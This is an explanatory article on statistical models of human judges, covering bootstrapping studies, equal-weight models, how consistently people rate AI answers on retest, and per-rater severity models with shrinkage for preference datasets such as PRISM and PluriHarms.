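The lens model equation shows why modelling the clinicians' average judgment didn't help. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, raising R_s from 0.77 to 0.89. It had also kept any valid departures from a weighted sum that the clinicians shared, so C rose from 0.08 to 0.13. Replacing the average with its model removed the remaining inconsistency, which raised validity by 0.036, but it also removed those departures, which lowered validity by 0.052.

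If all the raters' scores have the same spread, the validity of an average of n raters is:

validity of the average = v ÷ √[1/n + (1 − 1/n) × a]

Here v is the mean validity of the individual raters, and a is the mean correlation between one rater's scores and another's. If the typical clinician's validity is 0.28 and that of the average of 29 is 0.35, a is about 0.63. On this task, an average of two clinicians would then have a validity of about 0.31, the same as a model of one clinician, and an average of five would reach 0.33.

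The second clinician costs more, though, because every case needs a second paid rating, while a fitted model costs almost nothing to use. Goldberg suggested modelling the average where experts' time is scarce and using the average itself where even a small gain in accuracy matters. He thought modelling the average might still improve it when there are only a few judges.

The best single model, at 0.43, was well above the 29-person average, but Goldberg found no way to identify it without knowing the diagnoses. R_s didn't help, and agreement with the group helped only partly. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the average were about as valid as the average, while models of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse. A developer who kept only the raters closest to the majority would avoid the worst raters but might also lose the best.

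### Larger gains and an apparent exception

Modelling helped some other groups more than it helped the clinicians. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. The average correlation with the actual grades was 0.33 for the students' predictions and 0.50 for those of the models of them. Every model was more accurate than the student it was based on. When students at the University of Oregon made the same predictions, the average correlation was 0.37 for the students and 0.43 for their models.

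A linear model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person even when the true value is not a weighted sum of the cues. In an experiment that Yntema and Torgerson published in 1961, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters set the true value by multiplying the cues in pairs and adding the three products. After training, the judgements correlated 0.84 with the true values, while linear models of the judgements correlated 0.89 with them. The models did well because raising any of the three cues always raised the true value, and a weighted sum closely approximates such a relationship.

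Dawes knew of one published exception, in which most of the judges outperformed their models. Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly and their models 72 per cent, and 77 per cent of the officers outperformed their own models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were very skewed, with a few extreme values. He rescaled the ratios, refitted the models to the same judgements, and found that 72 per cent of the models now outperformed their officers.

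The rescaling reversed the result even though the judgements stayed the same, so an apparent advantage of people over models can be due to how the analyst measured the cues. Anyone who models raters of AI answers could have the same problem with length, since a few answers may be many times longer than the rest. In Libby's study, a much simpler method did better than both the people and the models. Ranking the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80 per cent of them correctly.

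### How large the gain usually is

Camerer predicted in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that the models would improve slightly on people's judgments, and later reviews mostly support this. Armstrong found that models were more accurate than people in eight tasks, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. He also reported three studies in which models of managers' decisions improved companies' production decisions.

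Karelaia and Hogarth combined 259 task settings from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. Mean validity was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for their models. These figures come from the 2007 working paper. The published 2008 version covers 249 settings from 86 papers, so its averages may differ somewhat. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' validity on the same cases used to fit them.

Most of these settings favoured the models. Typically, students in a laboratory received two or three numbers per case and predicted an outcome. The gain was smaller in settings that look more like rating AI outputs:

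| Setting | Number of settings | Mean gain from using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter supplies the cue values | 211 | 0.10 |
| People find or infer the cues themselves | 40 | 0.05 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.11 |
| People with some training | 29 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.01 |
| Laboratory | 208 | 0.10 |
| Field | 48 | 0.06 |
| Uncorrelated cues | 106 | 0.11 |
| Highly correlated cues | 25 | 0.04 |

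The categories overlap (field studies, for example, tended to have more correlated cues), so Karelaia and Hogarth used a regression to separate their effects. The gain was still about 0.04 smaller when people had to find the cues themselves. It was also smaller for experts and when cues were correlated.

People seem to learn something from the original material that a list of cues leaves out. In tasks with more than three cues, people who inferred the cues from the material had a mean validity of 0.62, versus 0.46 for those given the values. The first group applied their own weights less consistently but matched the best weighted sum more closely. The two groups worked on different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to seeing the material.

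Karelaia and Hogarth included many experiments in which people learned a task from repeated feedback. Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded those because people outside the laboratory rarely get such feedback. This left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 judges. The average gain was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. They counted 42 of the 52 tasks as gains, although some of those gains, including the ones for forecasts of temperature and rainfall, round to zero.

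| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Mean gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| Experts | 32 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Novices | 20 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Objective criterion | 33 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Test score as criterion | 15 | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
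| Someone's judgement as criterion | 4 | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 |

The apparently large differences between domains are mostly uncertain. The psychology figure depends on one study in which eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale and an examination. Two of its four tasks produced gains of 0.73 and 0.67, far above anything else in the review. Without that study, the average for psychology would be about 0.02 and the overall average about 0.06.

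The gap between experts and novices is more believable because Karelaia and Hogarth also found one, though the two reviews share many studies. But experts and novices mostly did different tasks, and Kaufmann and Wittmann don't think the evidence for an effect of expertise is clear. They do conclude that modelling works better with an objective criterion. With only four tasks in the subjective group and such a wide interval, their data aren't enough to show whether this is true.

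These averages may also be too low. Errors in measuring the judgements or the criterion weaken correlations, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* found larger gains after correcting for such errors. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain at 0.23 in the studies that allowed the correction. In medicine, the correction raised the gain from 0.01 to 0.35. With a change that large, the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions behind the correction. Corrected figures also estimate the gain with error-free measurements, so the uncorrected figure is a better guide for deciding whether to replace an actual rater's scores with a model's.

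### Random and equal weights

Dawes pointed out that the experiments don't establish the usual explanation for these gains, which is that judges have a sound rule but apply it erratically, while the model applies the same rule every time. The experiments compare an inconsistent person with a perfectly consistent equation, so the equation might do better through consistency alone, whatever its weights. Testing whether the judge's weights matter requires comparing the judge's model with an equally consistent equation whose weights came from somewhere else.

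Dawes and Corrigan made that comparison in 1974. They put the cues in standard units and set the sign of each one in advance, so that a higher value always pointed to a higher criterion. Then they drew the sizes of the weights at random. They built 10,000 such equations for each of five datasets and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The figures are correlations with the criterion:

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on the criterion, new cases |
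|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges. They did slightly worse for the clinicians, worse by a larger margin for the ellipses, and as well or better in the other three datasets. Equal weights did better than the judges' models in all five.

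In the fourth dataset, the University of Oregon's admissions committee had assessed applicants whom the faculty later rated as students. A simple sum of each applicant's test score, undergraduate grades and a measure of college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the committee's assessments. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for the committee's figure, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

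Equal weights also beat the regression on new cases in three of the four datasets that allow the comparison. The exception is the set of 861 psychiatric patients, which had about 78 cases per cue. Dawes suggests that a regression may need 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights do better than equal ones.

Equal weights outperform a typical set of random weights for a mathematical reason. Averaging many random equations cancels the differences in their weights and leaves an equation with equal weights. The formula for averaging raters also applies to equations. If each equation has some validity and they don't agree perfectly, their average is more valid than the typical equation.

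Random weights still contain human knowledge, because Dawes and Corrigan chose the signs and someone had already chosen which cues to record. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which cues to look for and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but poor at combining them. On his account, a model of a judge works because the judge's weights mostly have the right signs, which is usually enough.

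### Why different weights predict alike

Two weighted sums can have different weights and still rank cases similarly. Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated and in standard units. The covariance of the two sums is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. If X and Y correlate 0.5 with each other, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. Researchers call this a "flat maximum" because accuracy falls only slowly as the weights move away from the best ones.

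For AI answers, take an invented rater who gives accuracy a weight of 6 and clarity a weight of 2, with both cues in standard units. The table shows how closely this rater's equation agrees with one that weights the two cues equally, and with one that reverses the rater's priorities:

| Correlation between accuracy and clarity | Agreement with equal weights | Agreement with reversed weights (2 and 6) |
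|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These figures also determine how well the wrong weights would predict the rater's scores. The rater's residuals are uncorrelated with the cues, so the correlation between the scores and any other weighted sum of the cues is R_s multiplied by the agreement in the table. If R_s is 0.80 and the cues correlate 0.8, predictions from the reversed weights correlate 0.76 with this rater's scores. An analyst who saw only that correlation might think the equation described the rater well, although it reverses the rater's priorities. Statisticians call weights "weakly identified" when different sets of weights fit the data almost equally well.

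The remedy is to include answers in which the qualities conflict, such as accurate answers that are hard to follow and clear answers that are wrong. When accuracy and clarity have a correlation of −0.5, the two opposite raters' equations barely agree. The weights matter more once someone uses the equation to train a language model, because training may produce answers in which the usual correlations no longer hold. Two equations that agreed on the original answers could then reward very different things.

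A model's higher validity than its rater does not show that it has captured the rater's rule. In Goldberg's data, weights fitted to the clinicians' judgements gave a validity of 0.31, and weights unrelated to any clinician gave 0.30. Predicting the rater's judgements of new answers is a better test. If the fitted weights do this clearly better than equal weights, they have captured something specific to that rater.

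The choice of weights can still matter. The 29 clinicians' models all used the same 11 scores, but their validities ranged from 0.16 to 0.43. Dividing these by 0.46, the validity of the best weighted sum, gives values of G from about 0.35 to 0.93, so some clinicians' weights were much better than others. The flat maximum applies when the weights have the same signs and the cues aren't negatively correlated. When two raters give a cue opposite signs, their equations can make very different predictions.

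### What carries over to AI outputs

Raters of AI answers have to find the cues themselves, and Karelaia and Hogarth found an average gain of only 0.05 in such settings. The average for experts was 0.01. A gain of 0.10 or more is therefore a poor guess for a specialist checking a chatbot's medical advice. It is more plausible for an untrained rater scoring answers with a short checklist, because that task resembles the laboratory studies.

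PRISM's roughly 46 scores per rater are also few for fitting a model. Goldberg's models gained only 0.01 on average when he fitted them to 33 profiles, even though the cues were already measured and the patients were those whom the clinicians judged best. With so few judgements, equal weights could plausibly match a fitted model.

But equal weights require the analyst to know which way each cue points. This was easy for predicting grades, where higher test scores are a good sign. For AI answers, it is easy for factual errors but hard for length, caution or informality, which may help in one answer and hurt in another. Raters may also disagree about the direction. For those cues, the analyst can learn the direction from a fitted model but not from equal weights, and the flat maximum offers less protection against wrong weights.

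The lack of a criterion is a harder problem. Goldberg proposed his method for situations without a criterion, tested it where he had one, and assumed that the result would carry over. One could do the same with AI outputs by measuring the gain on questions with checkable answers and then modelling the same raters on requests for personal advice. This calls for caution, because in Goldberg's own data the gain changed sign between groups of patients who differed far less than these two kinds of question do. Using a specialist's opinion as the criterion doesn't solve the problem, because Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four tasks with that kind of criterion, and their estimate for those is compatible with a substantial gain or a substantial loss.

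When enough right answers exist, fitting the equation directly to them is more accurate than modeling the rater, as the 0.46 in Goldberg's study illustrates. A rater model is still useful in that case for finding out what the rater rewards.

All these studies measure accuracy by correlation. Critics objected that correlation ignores that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve choosing the best of a set, which requires only a good ranking. His reply holds for choosing the better of two AI answers or ranking chatbots, but not for deciding whether an answer is too dangerous to show anyone, because the correlation can be high even when every score is too low.

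Dawes's account of what experts do well also suggests that raters of AI outputs could record specific faults in an answer, which an equation would then combine. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features of each slide, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived. A model of those ratings would have predicted survival no better, since it could only reproduce how the doctors had combined the features. But a regression on the recorded features did predict survival.

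When there is no criterion to fit that equation to, someone has to choose the weights. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and the public dispute mixed facts about ballistics with views about what a bullet should do. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those qualities without recommending one. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. They found a bullet that, compared with the one in use, was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure people. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

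## Repeated ratings of the same AI outputs

An analyst can test whether raters are consistent with themselves by asking them for the same judgement twice, even when there is no right answer. Few researchers have done this with AI outputs, and their samples are small.

### Designing a retest

Researchers who ask people to rate the same outputs twice must first decide how long to wait between ratings. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how often language technology researchers measure people's agreement with themselves. Two of the studies in the review varied the gap. In one, people matched the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, then repeated the task after one week, two weeks or a month. In the other, people repeated their ratings after anything from a few minutes to a few days. Consistency fell as the gap grew in both studies, which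 could be because people forgot their earlier answers or because they changed the rule they were using. Abercrombie and colleagues chose a gap of two weeks for their own experiment.

Raters should not see their earlier ratings or know which items are repeats. When they choose between two outputs, the analyst should also swap the outputs' sides on the repeat. A rater who always picks the output on the left would be perfectly consistent if the sides stayed the same, but would pick a different output every time if they were swapped.

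The number of repeats needed depends on their purpose. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the ratings used to train language models may not reflect genuine preferences, recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. It estimates that repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Fifteen to 20 repeats should be enough to catch someone who answers at random, but are too few to separate a rater's stable remainder from noise. With 20 repeats, an observed correlation of 0.70 between the two rounds has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.87. If R_s² is 0.45, the stable remainder could be anything from zero to 42 per cent of the variation. With 100 repeats, the interval for the correlation narrows to between 0.58 and 0.79.

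### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items that get the same answer both times. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between tasks, because some agreement happens by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two sets of yes-or-no labels in which one label makes up 95 per cent of each set. The sets would agree 90.5 per cent of the time even if they were unrelated, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent is slightly worse than chance.

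Chance-corrected measures, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, allow for this:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha can also count a large disagreement on a scale as worse than a small one.

Correlation suits scores from 0 to 100, where exact matches are rare, and the variance split requires it. But it doesn't capture changes in severity, so it makes sense to report the average change in scores as well.

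### Two small retests

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. The same language model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to stored details about the person and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). They repeated 34 of the 46 preferences that had been strong the first time, but only 17 of the 29 that had been slight.

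If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall figure would be 57 to 77 per cent. But each person supplied seven or eight comparisons on average, and some people are probably more consistent than others. Even a correlation of 0.1 between one person's results would widen the interval to roughly 53 to 80 per cent. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 percentage points, with an interval from −7 to 37, so the retest doesn't establish that strong preferences are more consistent. They probably are, though, because noise is less likely to reverse a large difference in value than a small one. The researchers used only strong preferences to test models that predict people's choices.

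Agreement on an ordinary pair of answers could well be lower than 68 per cent, because a language model had picked these pairs for the large differences that the personal details made. The 75 comparisons also leave out every pair that the person had first called "about the same", which was the verdict in 18 per cent of the main study's judgements.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of AI answers were on a five-point scale. A day later, they rated the pairs again, scoring similarity of meaning and of form separately. In each round, every rater saw three pairs twice, with the two answers swapped and at least 12 other pairs in between. Both rounds together took about an hour, so a repeat could come within ten minutes of the original.

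| Judgement | Gap | Same answer both times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, all comparisons | 3 days | 51 of 75 (68%) | 57–77% |
| Preferred answer, first preference slight | 3 days | 17 of 29 (59%) | 41–74% |
| Preferred answer, first preference strong | 3 days | 34 of 46 (74%) | 60–84% |
| Overall similarity | Same session | 16 of 24 (67%) | 47–82% |
| Similarity of form | Same session | 18 of 24 (75%) | 55–88% |
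| Similarity of meaning | Same session | 19 of 24 (79%) | 60–91% |

The intervals treat every judgement as independent, so they are all somewhat too narrow. The percentages for preference and similarity aren't comparable, because two choices match by chance more often than two ratings on a five-point scale.

When raters repeated a similarity rating, their score never changed by more than one point, whereas two different raters differed by more than one point on meaning in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that Qiu and colleagues' raters had steady differences of opinion about what counts as similar meaning. But the gap between ratings was short, so some raters may have remembered their first score.

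### What 68 per cent agreement allows a model to predict

A retest can also be used to estimate the limit on how well any model can predict a rater's choices. Suppose a rater has a usual favourite in each pair and picks it with probability q, independently each time. The rater then makes the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the figure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A model that always predicted the favourite would then be right for 80 per cent of the choices, and no model could do better.

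The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. A rater who was certain about 36 per cent of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would also agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time, but no model could predict more than 68 per cent of that rater's choices. The limit is therefore between 68 and 80 per cent.

The same retest gives a ceiling for R_s. If ties are set aside and the rater picks each side equally often, chance agreement is 50 per cent and agreement corrected for chance is 0.36. With choices split evenly, this equals the correlation between the two rounds, so R_s can't exceed √0.36, or 0.60, the value for a model that captures everything repeatable in the rater's choices.

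### Larger studies

Abercrombie and colleagues ran the largest true retest with full figures, but they used ordinary text, not AI output. Sixteen people in the United States labelled 200 items twice, two weeks apart, giving 3,200 repeated judgements. The items covered four tasks, with 50 items each, such as deciding whether a message was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. People gave the same label both times in 74.2 per cent of cases. Individual rates ranged from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent, so the inconsistency didn't come from a few careless people. The researchers chose items on which earlier labellers disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on a typical batch.

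Two different people disagreed on 33.3 per cent of items, while one person disagreed with their own earlier label on 25.8 per cent. If everyone had the same tendencies on every item, these two rates would be equal. The noise seen within one person could thus account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between people. This matters when fitting a separate model to each rater, because much of what looks like a difference in taste may not recur.

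Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to sort items. If people agree with themselves but not with each other, the item should be a matter of opinion, and if they agree with neither themselves nor each other, it should be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers independently labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers often disagreed, and their final labels did not predict either kind of agreement.

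A bigger dataset on AI answers comes from *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026). Seven trained raters coded the same answers for 20 attributes in two rounds, and together with three experts they made about 6,400 judgements. Between rounds, the raters attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, so changes in their ratings reflect instruction as well as noise.

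### Near-duplicates in PRISM and PluriHarms

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms has planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. They used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then searched for pairs of nearly alike prompts with the same rater. The similarity threshold was 0.90 for PRISM and 0.70 for PluriHarms, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

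By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated a rate for each rater. The median was 36.7 per cent in PluriHarms, close to the overall rate, but 56.4 per cent in PRISM, nearly three times the overall rate. They conclude that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of their similar pairs.

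The two PRISM figures appear to come from different sets of pairs. An appendix to the paper counts 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same 0.90 threshold, 54.9 per cent of them inconsistent. A median of 56.4 per cent fits that larger set well. The average difference of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for PRISM also seems to come from the larger set. For the 683 pairs to average 23.7 points, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by about 63 points on average, even if all the others differed by 14, the most that still counts as consistent. But the 44 inconsistent pairs with identical content differed by only 35 points on average.

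The larger set probably consists mostly of pairs of different answers to the same prompt. Four answers to one opening message make six such pairs, so someone who started five conversations would supply 30, close to the set's average of about 31 per rater. Raters should score a good answer and a bad one differently, so the 56.4 per cent doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves. The 19.9 per cent is a better measure, but fewer than half of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

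The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs, with 392 observations, the two prompts differed in how harmful they were. One of the four paired a request for how to win the trust of children under 12 online with the same request about teenagers. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 29 per cent of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30.

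One pair of supposedly equivalent requests was about overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. One rater scored the first wording 100 and the second 0. But the 91 raters also scored the first wording 15 points higher on average, which random noise would not produce in a group that size. Either the wording swayed them or they saw a real difference between the requests. The first asked for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second asked for maximum power output, which may sound more like a legitimate aim.

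### Identical answers with different scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 of the 136 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the language model were the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

These 44 pairs cannot yield a reliability coefficient, because the sample includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Retest reliability compares the noise in repeated scores with the total variation, so it also needs the pairs with smaller differences. Forty-four large differences would mean very poor consistency if PRISM raters scored 60 identical pairs in all, but if they scored 600, about 93 per cent of the pairs would have differed by less than 15 points. Because of this selection, the average difference of 35 points cannot be used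 to estimate typical noise either.

The identical replies may also have followed different conversations or appeared beside better or worse alternatives. Some might have appeared side by side, since the chosen model gave two answers to each later message. A planned retest would keep the conversation and the alternatives the same for both ratings.

### Absent and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs by the likely reason for the difference. They attributed 25 to a lack of preference, which political scientists call a "non-attitude". Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion on it. Raters may likewise have no preference about a chatbot's greeting.

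They classed another 14 pairs as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more pairs looked like mistakes, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

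Ghafouri and colleagues would have developers discard or give less weight to ratings with no preference behind them, but keep ratings that reflect constructed preferences, with caution, and try to ask the question better. However, they assigned the categories by reading the content and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes on that basis, so the strong association they report between content and category partly results from how they assigned the categories. They acknowledge that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

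One could reply that existing models already allow for unstable choices. In a random-utility model, the kind behind the logistic equation for choices, someone who picks answer A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can reasonably learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. They object that the model treats people the same way when they have no preference at all or when their choices shift systematically with wording or the order of presentation.

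The objection is stronger for systematic shifts than for raters who have no preference. A person with no preference picks each answer half the time, which a random-utility model represents as zero difference in the answers' average value. Such choices add noise and waste money, but with enough data they don't favour either answer. Systematic shifts don't average out if every rater sees the same wording or order, and a reward model may learn to reward the wording. An analyst can add position or wording to the rater model as a cue, but only if it varies in the data independently of the answers' other qualities.

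### How rarely anyone asks twice

Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported people's agreement with themselves, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language technology, though many of the others had no reason to report it. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and most of these repeated judgements of translation quality. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out the time between ratings, and most of the rest repeated items within the same session.

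Haldar and Hockenmaier found the same gap in benchmarks that compare language models with human judges. Some benchmarks have several people rate each item, but none has the same person rate an item more than once. When a language model acting as a judge disagrees with a person, nobody can tell how often that person would have disagreed with themselves. Language models are also inconsistent. The most consistent of the three they tested gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 per cent of pairs of chatbot conversations.

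Without repeated ratings, an analyst can't split the variance in scores into taste and noise, and so can't tell whether two raters with similar weights but different scores have different preferences or are just inconsistent. To show that a rater's weights stay stable over time, the analyst would need the rater to score enough answers on a second occasion to fit the equation again.

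## Preference data: severity and use of the scale

Most datasets of human feedback contain too few judgements per person to estimate many weights for each rater. They can still show how harshly each person scores and how much of the scale that person uses. The simplest rater model estimates only these two things, from a single predictor that is the same for everyone, such as a reward model's estimate of each answer's quality:

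score = offset + slope × quality + residual

The offset measures the rater's severity. The slope is the number of points the rater adds when quality rises by one unit.

### Two raters and four answers

Suppose raters A and B score four answers. The last column shows other scores B might have given. All the figures are invented.

| Answer | Shared quality estimate | Rater A | Rater B | Rater B, if B disagreed about quality |
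|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 26 | 18 | 26 |
| 2 | 4 | 42 | 26 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 58 | 34 | 42 |
| 4 | 8 | 74 | 42 | 34 |

Rater A's scores follow the line 10 + 8 × quality, and rater B's follow 10 + 4 × quality. B's average is 20 points lower than A's and B uses half as much of the scale, but they rank the answers identically. The best single line for both, 10 + 6 × quality, typically misses their scores by 11 points, even though both raters are perfectly consistent.

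Both lines have an offset of 10, which hides B's severity, because the offset is the predicted score for an answer with a quality of zero and none of these answers is that bad. If the analyst first subtracts the average quality from each answer's quality, the offsets become the raters' average scores, 50 and 30.

In the last column, B gives the same four scores to different answers. B's average and range don't change, but B now prefers answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 3 to answer 4. No change of offset or slope could turn A's scores into these. The slope of B's best-fitting line falls from 4 to 2.4, and the correlation between B's scores and the quality estimate falls from 1 to 0.6. A low slope can therefore mean that a rater uses little of the scale or disagrees with the shared estimate of quality. To tell which, the analyst needs the correlation and the spread of the scores as well as the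 slope.

### Shrinkage

A line fitted to a handful of scores can be badly wrong. Shrinkage pulls each rater's estimate towards the average for all raters:

shrunken estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average estimate

ω = τ² ÷ (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true offsets (or slopes) across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. When raters differ a lot, ω is close to 1 and the rater's own data count for more. When the rater has given few scores, V is large and ω falls.

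The estimated offsets vary across raters because of both true differences and sampling error. Subtracting the average sampling variance V from the variance of the estimates therefore gives an estimate of τ², the variance of the true offsets. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it uses data on all the raters to form the starting assumption about each one.

For the PRISM participants, Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated a τ² of 115.7 for offsets, so the typical person's severity is about 11 points from the average. The residuals had a standard deviation of 23.5. With a centred predictor, V is 23.5² divided by the number of scores. Suppose the average offset is 60 and three raters each have an estimated offset of 40:

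| Scores given | V | ω | Shrunken offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | 48.9 |
| 46 | 12.0 | 0.91 | 41.9 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.95 | 40.9 |

Six scores are weak evidence that a rater is harsh, so the formula moves the rater's estimated severity almost halfway back to the average. After 100 scores, it barely changes the estimate. For slopes, V also depends on how much the answers varied in quality. A rater who saw only answers of similar quality has a poorly estimated slope, even if they scored many answers.

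### Separate lines for 1,394 raters

Raj got his shared quality estimate from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model he trained as a reward model on the pooled PRISM preferences. He then fitted a line for each of the 1,394 people who had scored at least six answers. He tested the lines by holding out one-fifth of each person's scores at a time. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of an error and gives large errors more weight.

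| Method | Error, in points out of 100 | Change from the common line |
|---|---|---|
| One common line | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Giving people their own lines produced 1.79 of the 2.19 points of improvement, and shrinkage produced the rest. The best method still missed by 23 points. Dividing the scores at random puts scores from the same conversation on both sides of the split. When Raj used a harder test that held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.9 per cent.

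Shrinkage matters more for people with few scores. Without shrinkage, separate lines needed about 20 scores per person to match the common line. Shrunken lines did better than the common line from five scores onward but worse with about three, so Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five scores.

For 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1 per cent), the shrunken line predicted worse than the common one. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because the held-out scores are noisy. But shrinkage minimises average error while making predictions worse for people who really are unusual and have given few scores. If such people come mostly from a group that is scarce in the data, the method will misrepresent that group in particular. Raj recommends checking for this. Demographic averages would not replace individual lines, since age, region, education, politics and fluency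 in English had no clear relation to the offsets or slopes, and gender accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in offsets.

The PRISM error figures also don't show whether a person with a low offset was a severe rater or scored poor answers. Raj centred the reward model's estimates on each person's own average, so the offset equals that person's average score, and PRISM raters seldom scored the same answers. In PluriHarms, everyone scored the same texts, and the shrunken lines reduced the error by 9.66 per cent compared with the common line. This is better evidence that people differ in severity.

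In PluriHarms, adjusting only the offsets or only the slopes made the predictions worse, while adjusting both improved them. Raj takes this to mean that both adjustments are necessary. However, his formula for the expected gain adds the two contributions, and neither can be negative, so according to the formula neither adjustment alone should make the predictions worse. The offset-only test may have measured offsets at a reward of zero, as in the first calculation for raters A and B, where an offset means little without its slope.

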